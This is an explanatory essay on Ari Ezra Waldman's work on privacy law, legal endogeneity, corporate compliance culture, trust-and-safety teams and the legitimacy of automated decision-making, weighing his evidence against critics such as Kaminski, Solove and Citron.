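# Ari Ezra Waldman on privacy law, algorithmic accountability and industry capture

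## How does Waldman think compliance can hollow out a law?

Ari Ezra Waldman is a professor of law and, by courtesy, of sociology at the University of California, Irvine, where he directs the Center for Technology & Justice. He has a law degree from Harvard and a doctorate in sociology from Columbia, and much of his work uses sociology to study what people in companies and agencies do with a statute after it passes. His three books are *Privacy as Trust* (2018), *Industry Unbound* (2021) and *Advanced Introduction to US Data Privacy Law* (2023). UC Irvine's profile page, *Ari Waldman*, also lists him as chair of the board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that campaigns for stronger privacy law. He therefore has a side in the policy debate, though that doesn't determine whether his arguments are right.

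Waldman asks why companies still collect personal data much as before, even though legislatures have passed more and stricter privacy laws. He puts some of the blame on weak statutes and poor regulators. His more distinctive claim is that companies' own efforts to comply can change what a law means, until completing the paperwork counts as obeying it.

### Two waves of privacy law

In *The New Privacy Law*, Waldman (2021) divides US privacy law into two waves. The first relied on notice and consent, which let a company use personal data if it disclosed the use and the person agreed or did not object. Companies wrote their own privacy policies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that became the main federal privacy regulator, mostly pursued companies that broke their own promises. Hardly anyone read the policies. The privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor estimated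 that reading the policy of every website a person visited would take 244 hours a year.

The second wave grew in 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect and California passed its Consumer Privacy Act. Both give people rights over the data companies hold about them, such as the right to see it or have it deleted. The GDPR also requires companies to keep records of what they do with data and to assess risky uses in advance. Between 2018 and 2021, members of Congress introduced eleven comprehensive privacy bills and state legislators introduced forty.

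Nearly all of these bills combined individual rights with self-monitoring by companies. Waldman counts thirty-six proposals with a right of access, thirty-five with a right to deletion and thirty with a right to opt out of some tracking. Across the bills he also finds sixteen kinds of internal programme, office and practice, including staff training, privacy officers and impact assessments. He calls this combination the rights/compliance model and concludes that it makes more work for companies without seriously limiting a business built on extracting data.

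He also describes the first wave's ideology as classically liberal, because the state left the market alone, and the second's as neoliberal, because the state acts but takes its values from the market. One can doubt these labels and still accept the count of provisions. Managerialism matters more to his argument. It means running public or private bodies so that efficiency and innovation come before other values. Waldman concedes that good management need not conflict with a law's purpose, but he worries that the second wave leaves managers to interpret the law.

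### Edelman's theory and workplace discrimination

Waldman explains why that is dangerous with a theory from the sociolegal scholar Lauren Edelman. In *Working Law* (2016), she asked why so much inequality of race and sex persisted at work fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. Her answer, as Waldman (2020) presents it in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, was legal endogeneity, in which the organisations that a law is meant to govern come to shape its meaning.

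The process begins with a vague statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics, but it does not define discrimination or set out how a court should recognise it. Human resources staff and in-house lawyers have to turn it into instructions for their own firm. Because the firm pays them to protect it, they tended to focus on reducing the risk of lawsuits under Title VII rather than on removing inequality.

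Companies then created nondiscrimination policies, trainings, grievance procedures and diversity offices. Edelman and Waldman both acknowledge that some of these do real good. But a company can also write a policy and never enforce it, or appoint a diversity officer and give her no power. Its compliance is then only symbolic, with the outward signs of obedience but not the result the law was meant to produce. Professionals shared their designs with colleagues at other firms, and soon whole industries had similar structures.

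After that, people applied the law day to day through the structures. An employee who believed her boss had discriminated against her went first to the diversity officer, then perhaps to an internal review team, and at each stage the people judging her complaint worked for the company. If she sued anyway, the company's lawyers could cite the same procedures as evidence of fair treatment. Many employees never sued, because the internal process discouraged them.

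In the last step, Edelman found, judges gave companies' procedures increasing weight. They began by mentioning the procedures, later treated them as relevant evidence, and in some cases accepted their mere existence as enough. Two Supreme Court decisions on sexual harassment contributed to this shift. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Court held that a grievance procedure did not by itself protect an employer, but suggested that a better procedure might. *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) turned that suggestion into a defence, which let an employer avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies on offer.

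That rule makes some sense, because it gives employers a reason to set up a complaints system. But a company can prove that a system exists far more easily than anyone can prove that it works, so the argument in court shifts from the harassment to the system.

### The same steps in privacy law

Waldman's clearest privacy example is a duty the FTC imposed on Google. In 2011 the company settled charges that it had misled customers of Google Buzz. The settlement required it to set up a "comprehensive privacy program" and have a qualified, independent outsider assess the program every two years. Like Title VII, the settlement stated a goal and left the company's staff to decide much of what would satisfy it.

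Privacy staff, like their colleagues in human resources, often frame legal duties as risks to the firm. Waldman points to the field's trade body, the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which promoted data minimisation (collecting no more data than a purpose needs) as a way to reduce corporate risk, whereas the GDPR requires it to reduce risk to the people whose data is collected. His interviews inside companies, covered in the next section, give more evidence of this framing.

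The assessment then became a symbol of compliance. In an ordinary audit, an outsider examines evidence and reaches her own conclusion, but an FTC assessment can rest on what management asserts. In words that closely followed the FTC's order, Google's first assessor reported that the company had a process for identifying foreseeable privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers as support. The public copy of that report is redacted, so the assessor may have had more support than Waldman could see, but the passages he cites contain little evidence.

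Similar privacy programmes and assessments became standard in FTC settlements. After Google's Street View cars collected data from unsecured wireless networks, thirty-eight states got the company to agree to another privacy programme. When members of the public asked for tougher audits of Facebook in 2012, the FTC replied that the assessments, done every two years, would be an important means of monitoring. Waldman, citing the government's 2019 complaint against Facebook, writes that the company routinely lied to the FTC in those assessments. The settlement that followed again let the assessor work from documents Facebook provides.

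The early steps match Title VII well, but the last one matches less closely. The judges Edelman studied let employers off because procedures existed. Facebook had its assessments on file, but the government still sued it and obtained a civil penalty. The FTC also took action against TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, for skipping the yearly checks it had promised. The example therefore shows a regulator relying on weak evidence, but it does not show a court excusing a violation because the paperwork was in order. Waldman says that the process is incomplete in privacy law.

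The first step is open to objection too. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who has written extensively on the GDPR, argues that its vague terms become clear when read with European regulators' published guidance, and that the system is meant to work this way. Waldman answers that the guidance is itself vague and that enforcement comes late. The FTC, by its own count, brings only about ten privacy cases a year, and meanwhile companies settle into their own reading of the law. How far the theory holds for privacy law depends on whether later guidance can change those early habits, which is an empirical question.

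### Why this is different from regulatory capture

Waldman thinks a similar process, regulatory capture, happens as well, in which an industry wins over the agency or legislature that should control it. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022) he describes technology companies that spend heavily on lobbying, fund trade groups to publish policy papers, and offer lucrative jobs to former officials. He also notes that the FTC drew on statements from Google's director of public policy when it wrote guidance on mobile privacy.

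Legal endogeneity can occur even if nobody lobbies the judge and the compliance officer cares a great deal about privacy. The meaning of the law shifts because only companies have worked out in detail what compliance looks like. A ban on officials taking industry jobs would help against capture but do little about endogeneity. Addressing endogeneity would take rules that specify outcomes, or outsiders who check results.

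The two problems can make each other worse, though. Defenders of collaborative governance, in which agencies and companies share the work of regulating, say government lacks the industry's expertise and cannot keep pace with new technology. They know this invites capture, so they rely on a strong regulator in the background to keep companies honest. Waldman replies that the arrangement weakens the regulator, because if companies hire the assessors, Congress has less reason to pay for public ones. His argument rests on incentives, and a history of FTC budgets would strengthen it.

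### Why the bills look alike

The same article addresses why a polarised Congress and twenty-eight very different states would settle on one kind of privacy law, a question the two waves leave open.

Waldman draws on performativity, the idea that repeated actions can create the social categories they seem only to express. The philosopher Judith Butler made the best-known version of this argument, about gender. Waldman adds a psychological mechanism, people's tendency to confuse what is frequent with what is proper. He cites the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who wrote that when a politician keeps doing outlandish things, the conduct comes to seem more normal and therefore less bad.

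He thinks privacy law works the same way. Only three of the FTC's 271 privacy and security actions since 1998 ended in a federal court opinion, so officials and lawyers have come to think of enforcement as settlement. Privacy officers who fill in impact assessments come to think that the law consists of filling them in. Everyone else clicks on consent banners and comes to see privacy as a matter of personal control. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg used the word "control" forty-nine times in one Senate hearing. In Waldman's view, legislators wrote these familiar practices into their bills because they could no longer imagine anything else.

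A simpler rival explanation is that they copied. The legal scholar Anu Bradford predicted a "Brussels Effect", in which global companies would adopt European rules because the market is too big to give up. Other governments would follow, partly because the EU restricts data transfers to countries without adequate protection. Anupam Chander, Kaminski and William McGeveran give more credit to California, where a few activists used the state's unusual lawmaking process to get an act passed.

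Waldman replies that Europe had a privacy directive in force from 1995, and US legislators did not imitate it. He also notes that elements of the new bills predate the GDPR. The Google settlement dates from 2011, and a US government report recommended rights of access and correction in 1973. He argues, too, that European regulators accept more than one route to adequate protection, so American legislators could have limited data collection outright but chose not to.

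These replies show that the elements were old, but not that habit put them in the bills. The timing suggests copying, since American companies were running privacy programmes years before 2018, yet the rush of bills came only after Europe and California had acted. Waldman notes that the drafters of a similar Canadian bill explicitly modelled it on the GDPR. Some of the older corporate practice also came from Europe, because privacy officers had written internal rules to fit the 1995 directive. And he counts three bills that would have imposed fiduciary duties on data collectors (duties to act in the user's interest, like those of a trustee), so at least some legislators could imagine an alternative. Perhaps copying explains when the bills came, and habit helps to explain why legislators copied these parts and left out stricter limits. The drafters' own accounts could help test this.

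### The argument over individual rights

Half of the model consists of individual rights, which Waldman thinks do little to limit corporate power. In *Privacy's Rights Trap* (2022), he argues that rights shift the burden of regulation onto people who mostly cannot carry it, while companies decide how far those rights reach in practice. Rights also lead people to see privacy as their own responsibility, and they displace structural reform.

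Waldman's deepest objection is that many of the harms are social. He draws on Salomé Viljoen, who distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a user and a platform from the "horizontal" relations among people with similar characteristics. Companies learn patterns from some people's data and apply them to others like them. Even if a woman has her own records deleted, a company can still draw inferences about her from other people's data. This objection seems right, and improving the deletion form would not solve the problem.

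Waldman's argument that companies use people's privacy rights against them has weaker support. He quotes a lawyer for Facebook who told a federal judge in 2019 that users had "no privacy interest" in information they had consented to share. But this is a defendant's argument, and a ruling that adopted it would be better evidence. The example also concerns consent, and Waldman is only predicting that companies will extend the tactic to rights of access and deletion.

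Kaminski offers the best defence of rights, though she accepts much of the criticism. In *The Case for Data Privacy Rights*, she argues that individual rights are necessary but not sufficient. They express the ideas of dignity and autonomy that underlie privacy law around the world, they may help a statute survive a First Amendment challenge, and they play a part in governance. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, stands somewhere between the two. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove (2023) calls rights an important component of regulation but says lawmakers expect far too much of them.

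Kaminski's point about governance bears most directly on legal endogeneity. In *Data Protection*, Kaminski (2024) reviews a book by Ignacio Cofone and agrees that much consent-based control rests on fallacies. But she argues that liability can bring information to light when regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee, and that it lets courts as well as regulators interpret broad standards. Compliance offices would then no longer have the final say on what those standards mean.

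Title VII gives reason to doubt this hope. Employees could and did sue under it, but the courts came to defer to company procedures. Kaminski does not claim that liability is enough on its own. She also stresses the value of a court that can draw on a human rights instrument and will sometimes put data privacy first. The EU's Court of Justice fits that description because it applies a charter that names data protection as a right. Judges hearing cases under an American privacy statute would have no equivalent text.

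## What did he find inside technology companies, and do critics accept it?

According to Edelman's theory, a company's staff decide what a vague law means in practice. To see whether this happens with privacy law, Waldman spent several years interviewing the people who handle it and watching some of them work. He published the results in two articles, an essay and a book between 2018 and 2021.

### Engineers who left privacy to others

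For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed nearly eighty engineers, programmers and web designers over sixteen months in 2016 and 2017. Their employers ranged from Google and Facebook to start-ups, and the article concentrates on interviewees who had worked in high-tech firms. He also interviewed fourteen lawyers at private firms who advised companies on privacy.

Many of the technologists had a narrow idea of privacy. Some thought it meant telling users what happened to their data so they could choose. Nine explicitly equated it with encryption, and several more talked about it in terms of security. Under either definition, an engineer can encrypt a database, leave the notice to the lawyers and consider the job done, even if the product collects far more data than it needs.

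A senior product manager in Silicon Valley told Waldman that the company "really cared about customers trusting us. But that wasn't my job." The manager saw the job as building a platform that worked and that nobody could hack. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined their company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Several engineers had never met a privacy specialist at work, so they relied on intuition when a privacy question came up.

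Google had a privacy team, but former employees said it focused on security and rarely took part in design. One recalled a manager saying that privacy had "checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." An outside lawyer said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC because nobody else read them.

Waldman says that the answers from these interviews cannot be generalised to all engineers or lawyers. About a third of the interviewees came through snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others, and this tends to produce people who resemble one another. Waldman found others at conferences and through the mailing list of a group for LGBTQ technology workers. The sample included no African American technologists. An engineer who said the company had no privacy policy for designers may also be wrong, although a policy that its designers have never heard of has little effect on their work.

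### Staff who measured the risk to the company

For the 2020 article that the previous section drew on, Waldman studied privacy professionals. He attended their conferences and webinars, read their trade journals, distributed a survey and interviewed people in industries from aerospace to retail. The interviews add to his point that staff tend to treat legal duties as risks to the firm, such as a fine, a lawsuit or bad press.

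He put this to a small group of privacy professionals and corporate lawyers at two conferences. They all knew that the GDPR is concerned with risks to consumers, so they hadn't misread the law. But a deputy general counsel said that many of the programmes he had seen were built around risks to the organisation instead, and a lawyer at an international firm agreed that this often happens.

Waldman concedes that this framing is useful. A possible fine of 4 percent of global revenue gets an executive's attention, and it can win privacy staff a place in important decisions. But he worries about what happens to the work afterwards. He later told Solove, in *Ari Waldman Interview*, about two companies that had reduced their privacy impact assessments to a small chart on engineers' desks. At one, engineers were told to "just check 'no'" in every box. The staff who wrote the chart explained that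 they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

This example is vivid, and damning for those two companies. But the publications overlap. The 2020 article's description of box-checking reviews relies on the same interviews with former Google employees as the 2018 article. The publications are better treated as one body of evidence that grew over time than as separate studies that reached the same result.

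### Vendors who put legal judgements into software

Companies also buy compliance from outside vendors. Waldman interviewed vendors' executives and watched product demonstrations. Nymity offered an automated privacy programme that included policies and procedures. AuraPortal sold a "GDPR Accelerator" and promised compliance in record time.

Developers of this kind of software have to settle legal questions that the law leaves open. The GDPR, for example, requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data such as health records. Waldman argues that neither the regulation nor the official guidance makes clear what more a user must do for unambiguous consent to become explicit. Anyone who builds a consent form therefore has to decide. Every client that installs the product adopts that decision, probably without noticing that someone made a legal judgement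 on its behalf.

He wrote about vendors again in "Outsourcing Privacy", a 2021 essay in Notre Dame Law Review Reflection (*Volume 96, Issue 4*). In his summary for ProMarket, *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, he objects to vendors "making legal conclusions without legal expertise, and burying those conclusions in code". He adds that outsourcing affects companies unevenly, since buying a product is often cheaper than building one and only some firms have the expertise to build.

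The argument seems sound but incomplete, because a vendor could also employ good lawyers and build a stricter reading of the law into its product than a small client would have reached alone. Whether vendors raise or lower the standard depends on what clients pay them for, and Waldman's evidence on that point is mostly marketing in which vendors stress speed and ease.

### Employees who cared about privacy

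In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman brings this material together and adds fieldwork inside companies, which he says took nearly four years and included interviews, surveys, internal documents and observation of design work. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell, counts 125 interviews. ZDNET's *Industry Unbound, book review* reports that Waldman embedded himself in three companies, which he does not name.

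Waldman offers two explanations for how technology companies can keep collecting more data while many of their employees sincerely work for privacy. The first is what he calls coercive bureaucracy, in which managers steer the work by cutting privacy budgets, isolating privacy staff from other departments and placing them low in the reporting hierarchy. The second is habit, through which staff come to mistake their daily paperwork for the law. He thinks habit also helps explain why the privacy bills look alike.

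Waldman's best example is a privacy team at a medium-sized company, where he spent more than a week. The team produced policies, impact assessments and a report on making privacy notices more readable. It also completed what it called a comprehensive privacy review of the company's products, but he told Solove that the review covered only the privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. When team members talked about why they had chosen this career, they described privacy as something much broader than user choice. When he pointed out the difference between this view and their work, they gave him incredulous looks and said, for instance, that transparency couldn't be bad.

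This is stronger evidence than an interview alone, because he could compare what people said with what they had written. It is less clear what it shows about their beliefs. Waldman talks of "false consciousness", but he also allows that people may dislike having their inconsistencies pointed out. Their work may also reflect the law. American privacy law had long focused on notice and choice, so a team told to keep the company within the law would produce a lot of both, whatever its members believed.

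Only seventeen of the ninety technologists Waldman interviewed or observed were women, as Cofone and Lalande note in *Plus ça change*, their review of the book. In design meetings, he recorded seven occasions when men ignored a woman's idea and then repeated it. He argues that this also affects the products, because women and members of other groups that face more stalking and harassment are more likely to spot those dangers in a design. That is plausible, but his counts don't show what the products would have looked like otherwise.

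### What chief privacy officers said

Waldman was responding to *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), a much more optimistic study in which the law and information scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their profession regarded as leaders. As Waldman summarises their findings, the officers treated legal rules as a minimum and described themselves as stewards of customers' data. They credited this approach to the FTC's growing activity, state laws that made companies disclose data breaches, and pressure from advocates and the press. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that the vagueness of American privacy law had helped, because it gave these officers room to use their judgement.

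That conclusion is awkward for the theory of legal endogeneity, which holds that the trouble begins with vague law. In his first, mild response, Waldman accepted that the officers were sincere and doubted only that their ideas reached the engineers who designed the products. Bamberger and Mulligan had described officers who placed privacy specialists within business units, but many engineers in Waldman's research couldn't remember meeting one. His later book was more critical, and Ohm, in Jotwell, calls it a "respectful corrective" to Bamberger and Mulligan's more favorable account.

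Both studies could be right about their interviewees. Chief privacy officers know the policy, but engineers are probably a better source on what reaches the product because they know whether anyone follows that policy.

In 2018 Waldman compared engineers from his own research with privacy officers from another study, so some of the gap between them may have come from comparing well-run firms with ordinary ones. His fieldwork for the book covered both groups within the same company. According to Cofone and Lalande, the book opens with his visit to a technology company, where he met a chief privacy officer, privacy lawyers and software engineers and found that they did not agree on what privacy meant.

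### How far the cases reach

In 2018 Waldman presented his interviews as evidence of how some technologists think. In 2021 he wrote that the largest companies in the information industry had built "a house of cards of compliance structures". He had more evidence by then, but three companies and 125 interviews still cover only a small part of the industry, and he did not choose them at random.

Case studies like these can show that a process exists and how it works, but they are much worse at showing how common it is. Other researchers can't check his findings because the companies are anonymous, which was probably a condition of access. The research also lacks a comparison group. Waldman names some exceptions, including the Signal messaging app and the Firefox browser, and a study of how privacy staff work at organisations like those would test his explanation well. If staff there fill in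 the same checklists and the products still protect privacy, the checklists are not the main problem.

Reviewers have mostly not pressed this point. Ohm is almost wholly favourable and calls the data rigorously gathered. Cofone and Lalande do question the book's scope, but their complaint is that it never defines the boundaries of the "information industry", which leaves readers unsure where its lessons apply. They suggest that the technology firms may be one case of a much larger problem, since companies throughout the economy now profit from data. That may be true, but showing it would take fieldwork in banks or supermarkets.

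### The book's remedies and Solove's disagreement

Waldman wants what he calls counterweights to corporate power, some of them legal. He would ban certain technologies, including facial recognition, and require independent auditors to follow fixed standards, as they do under securities law. He would also shift the law from consent towards duties on companies. Cofone and Lalande also list his proposals to integrate privacy staff more closely into design teams and to teach future engineers more ethics and social science. Ohm draws attention to his proposal for a union of privacy workers.

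The union proposal responds to half of his diagnosis. If staff keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, job security should help them speak. It would do less to change habits, because a privacy officer who sincerely believes that a better consent button is a victory for users will keep designing consent buttons after joining a union.

Solove, who has known the privacy profession for years and sells training to it, disagrees with Waldman and thinks many privacy programmes and legal provisions are generally good, though he says the book's criticisms "must be reckoned with". He asked Waldman whether such programmes are inherently hollow or just badly run. Waldman replied that the approach itself is flawed. He could see no way for an internal programme to work as real governance, and said a regulator should ignore the paperwork and look at whether products protect privacy.

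Waldman found programmes that failed and explains well why they did, but this doesn't establish his conclusion that every programme must fail. He himself reported in 2018 that companies which had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at making privacy part of design. That suggests internal programmes can do some good when a regulator is pressing hard. Solove's more moderate position fits the evidence better, although Waldman is surely right that nobody can tell a good programme from a bad one by counting its documents.

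### From privacy teams to platform safety teams

Waldman finished the book before the boom in generative AI, so it has no direct evidence about the people who now review AI models. He has since extended the theory to another group, the "trust and safety" staff who write and enforce online platforms' rules against abuse. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) draws on his field research and the experience of his co-author Danielle Citron, a law professor who has advised many of these companies.

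In trust and safety, unlike in privacy law, the practices came before the legal duties. Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. In a conversation that Jackson (2025) hosted for *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, Citron recalled that Del Harvey, who handled abuse at Twitter with almost no staff, asked her in 2009 to help explain online stalking to the company's leaders. Citron dates the real growth to around 2014, when the harassment of women in gaming and the posting of celebrities' stolen nude photos made the news and advertisers complained. By the mid-2010s, the biggest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work.

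Companies have recently fired many of these people and removed safety features. Citron and Waldman argue that the field is turning into a compliance operation that produces paperwork, rather than collapsing as it may appear to be. Keller (2024) had noticed the same trend in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, which described content moderation as becoming a "compliance function", with safety teams that companies run like factories and auditors inspect like investment banks.

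If safety teams did their more ambitious work while the law required little of them, then open-ended discretion inside a company is sometimes productive, which is close to Bamberger and Mulligan's view. Waldman can reply that the companies were following their own interests the whole time, and Citron's story about the advertisers supports him. But he would still need to explain why outside pressure produced real work in one period and paperwork in the next.

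Dean Jackson, a writer on technology policy, thinks politics is the missing explanation. In *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, Jackson (2025) points out that Meta loosened its hate speech rules and that xAI's chatbot Grok produced extremist output. He attributes harms like these to companies no longer fearing the consequences, and thinks a culture of compliance has little to do with them. He argues that many achievements in trust and safety had been backed more by social pressure and the threat of regulation than by regulation itself.

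Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, gave Jackson an account that fits this. He said that employees often saw a problem long before the company acted, and that they got their way only when it became a public scandal. After the revelations about Russian influence operations and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested Facebook users' data, the company told every product team to set up its own group to look for harms. Allen remembers the company taking this seriously. Citron agreed that many employees cared, but said that Google had been the hardest company to persuade on intimate images posted without consent because of its business model.

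Jackson's explanation of why companies cut their safety teams seems better. Citron and Waldman may still be right about how the remaining staff spend their time, since a company that wants to do the minimum will do what regulators check.

Jackson also uses the argument to question its proponents' own proposals. He likes their idea of a union for safety workers but doubts that it could succeed while the federal labour board is so weak. They also support changing Section 230 along the lines of the proposed Intimate Privacy Protection Act, which would require platforms to have procedures for reporting and removing certain kinds of abuse. Jackson says the draft is vague and that companies would need extensive processes to show they had complied. By Waldman's own theory, the platforms' staff would end up deciding what such a law means.

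## Why does he reject procedural safeguards for automated decisions?

Companies and public agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job, parole or home care. Many legal scholars who worry about this want better procedures around the software. In his short 2019 essay *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman argues that these procedures will fail as they have in privacy law, and that outsiders should test what the software does.

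### The case against the software

The essay opens with four complaints that were already familiar in 2019. Automated systems make mistakes because they only estimate probabilities. Waldman gives the example of a program trained by researchers to tell wolves from dogs, which labeled any picture with snow as a wolf because most of the wolves it was trained on stood in snow. The systems are also hard to examine, because the owner keeps them secret or only specialists can understand them. They invade privacy by inferring facts that people never disclosed, such as a pregnancy. And they repeat the bias in their data, so a tool trained on biased criminal records will overestimate the risk that a Black defendant reoffends.

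Waldman accepts that human officials have most of the same faults as software. He says that if error, opacity and bias were the main problem, the rules that work for human decision-makers would work for software with a few changes, but he is more concerned with who gains power.

A policy such as giving home care to people who need it leaves room for judgement, but turning it into code requires weights and cut-offs, and the engineer who picks them partly decides who gets care. Waldman quotes a programmer who told two other scholars that "it's not our job to figure out if it's right or not". In his own interviews, he also found engineers who left privacy to others.

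Managerialism explains why organisations accept this arrangement. Software is fast and cheap, so a firm or agency that puts efficiency first will want it before anyone has asked whether its decisions are fair. Equality then comes to mean only that everyone goes through the same code.

Waldman concludes that automated decision-making is "presumptively illegitimate" until someone shows that it reflects more than efficiency and innovation. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the software, rather than banning it. But the presumption is harder to defend than his complaints. A manager who cares only about efficiency will also rush human caseworkers through their files, so the argument isn't specific to software. Scale might be a better reason for treating software differently, since one bad cut-off affects every applicant in a state.

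### What the procedures are for

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) made an early and influential case for the approach that Waldman criticises. American administrative law gives people notice and a hearing when an agency decides their case, and gives the public a say when an agency makes a rule. Citron argued that automated systems decide cases and make rules without following either set of procedures. Programmers alter the rules as they write them into code, where the public and the courts can't review them, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. She proposed an inquisitorial system of quality control, in which officials look for faults themselves instead of waiting for an applicant to prove one.

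Colorado's benefits system illustrates her worry. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) recounts that the system used over 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. The system ended Medicaid coverage for breast cancer patients by applying income limits that no law authorised. A public rulemaking might well have caught those limits.

Other scholars have proposed more safeguards. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, recommended algorithmic impact assessments. Kaminski reads the GDPR as entitling people to an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision. Michael Froomkin and Meg Leta Jones, among others, want to keep a human involved with the power to overrule the machine.

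Waldman says procedural safeguards make some sense, but he expects companies to make them merely symbolic, as legal endogeneity predicts. A company can write an impact assessment before launch and produce it years later as a defence. An explanation is little use to someone without technical training, and a human reviewer has only the power the organisation gives her.

He also thinks procedure can make an unjust system look fair. He draws a parallel with law professor Paul Butler's criticism of the effects of *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Supreme Court decision that gave poor criminal defendants a right to a lawyer. Butler argued that the right made the courts appear impartial and discouraged people from asking why the system is stacked against the poor. Waldman fears that legislators who have required an impact assessment will likewise consider their job done.

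The parallel does not fully support Waldman's rejection of procedural safeguards. Few people who accept Butler's point would take the lawyers away, and his point is a reason to add to procedure rather than abandon it.

A lawsuit in Arkansas is a good argument for procedure. In 2016 the state replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that set disabled residents' hours of care. It cut an amputee's hours because he had no "foot problems". Residents sued, officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked, and a federal court stopped the state from using it.

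Waldman could correctly reply that the judge worked for neither the agency nor the vendor, which suggests that the important difference is between procedures an organisation runs for itself and procedures that outsiders control. Waldman blurs this difference when he says that all the proposals rely on process. By his own account, Citron's recommendations include testing the systems, which is close to what he wants. Lawsuits have limits, though. Calo and Citron report that New York officials were still using the Arkansas algorithm after the case.

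Calo and Citron have also come to agree with Waldman in part. They write that scholars, themselves included, concentrated on restoring due process and neglected a more basic problem. Legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly, and an agency that buys software it doesn't understand gives up both. They would still let agencies use technology, but want them to choose tools that add to their expertise.

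### Two experiments on legitimacy

The essay defines legitimacy as the socially constructed propriety of an authority's power to decide for others, so what people accept matters. In well-known research on why people obey the law, Tom Tyler found that they will often accept a decision that goes against them if the process was fair. Waldman and Kirsten Martin, a professor at Notre Dame's business school, tested whether this holds for algorithms.

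In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) studied decisions by companies. They ran nine surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, with between 384 and 538 respondents in each. Every respondent read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions, such as whether a grocery store hires an applicant or which songs an app suggests. The researchers randomly varied details like the outcome and the safeguard. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, using a slider with a hidden scale from −100 to +100.

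In a second experiment from the same year, *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin used the same method for government decisions, from repairing potholes to granting parole. They had 294 people rate decisions made by software and 305 rate the same decisions made by humans. The table shows how each safeguard changed the rating of software's decisions, compared with telling people only that a computer had made them. The company figures come from the survey that left out outcomes.

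| Safeguard | Company decisions (Martin and Waldman) | Government decisions (Waldman and Martin) |
|---|---|---|
| Right of appeal | +4.54 | not tested |
| Yearly outside audit | −3.01 | not tested |
| Professional who oversees the decision | −6.49 | +11.08 |
| Impact assessment | −6.58 | not tested |
| No notice or oversight | no direct comparison | −23.02 |

Outcomes mattered far more than most of these safeguards. In the company study, a bad outcome lowered the rating by 43.90 points. Decisions with good outcomes had an average rating of 33.23, but this fell to −34.18 when respondents learned that the software had partly relied on race. In the government study, each extra ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.80 points for software and 14.84 for human officials.

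Martin and Waldman also write that good outcomes help only with important decisions, but their own averages show a larger gap between good and bad outcomes for trivial decisions.

These results support the essay's doubts about paperwork, since impact assessments did worse than a bare notice. But they don't support dismissing procedure in general. When the outcome was bad, a right of appeal raised the average rating from −4.07 to 17.89, much as Tyler would have predicted. The results also give little support to Waldman's own remedy, outside audits, which lowered the rating by about three points on a 200-point scale in one survey and raised it by about the same amount in another.

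The finding on human oversight may be the most useful one for Waldman. Respondents in the government study read only that the organisation "hires a professional to oversee the decision", not whether this person could change it. They gave software with such an overseer an average rating of 8.94, against −8.72 for decisions that humans made alone. One could read this as experimental evidence of Butler's veneer, but nearly the same wording lowered ratings in the company study, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

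Both articles acknowledge that the respondents weren't a representative sample of Americans. A more basic limit is that authority can seem legitimate without being justified. Even if every respondent approved, a survey couldn't establish that a state may keep a man in prison because of a risk score. Waldman and Martin say their study doesn't address whether automated decisions respect equality or dignity.

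The essay defines legitimacy by social acceptance but draws a moral conclusion, that systems which fail a test of values should not be used. If the public accepted a biased hiring tool, Waldman would surely still call it illegitimate. He needs a theory of when one person may rightly decide for another, including when the decision-maker is a private company. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) takes up that question and notes that philosophers who study legitimacy have long focused on the state.

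### Who does the audit, and by what standard?

Waldman wants legislatures to set out the values that automated decisions must respect, and independent experts to test systems against them before and after deployment. His main example is Gender Shades, in which computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. Waldman calls his proposal auditing the code, but Buolamwini and Gebru found the problem by checking the programs' answers.

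The same essay lists audits, impact assessments and checklists among the procedures that can't by themselves prove a system fair. His 2020 article on privacy law also treats audits as possible symbols of compliance. He can avoid the contradiction if he means two kinds of audit. In one, the auditor confirms that a company has a process, as Google's assessor did for the FTC, and in the other, the auditor measures what the product does to people. That is a good distinction, and only the second kind would satisfy his argument.

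Waldman's models for auditing automated systems make the auditors' independence hard to maintain. He would require companies to hire auditors to test the systems before deployment, much as the GDPR requires some companies to appoint data protection officers. These officers can be employees of the companies they monitor. The GDPR forbids companies to dismiss them for doing their jobs, but managers can still withhold money and information from them, as Waldman later said happened to privacy staff. His other model, the independent audit committee that US securities law requires of public companies, consists of the company's own directors.

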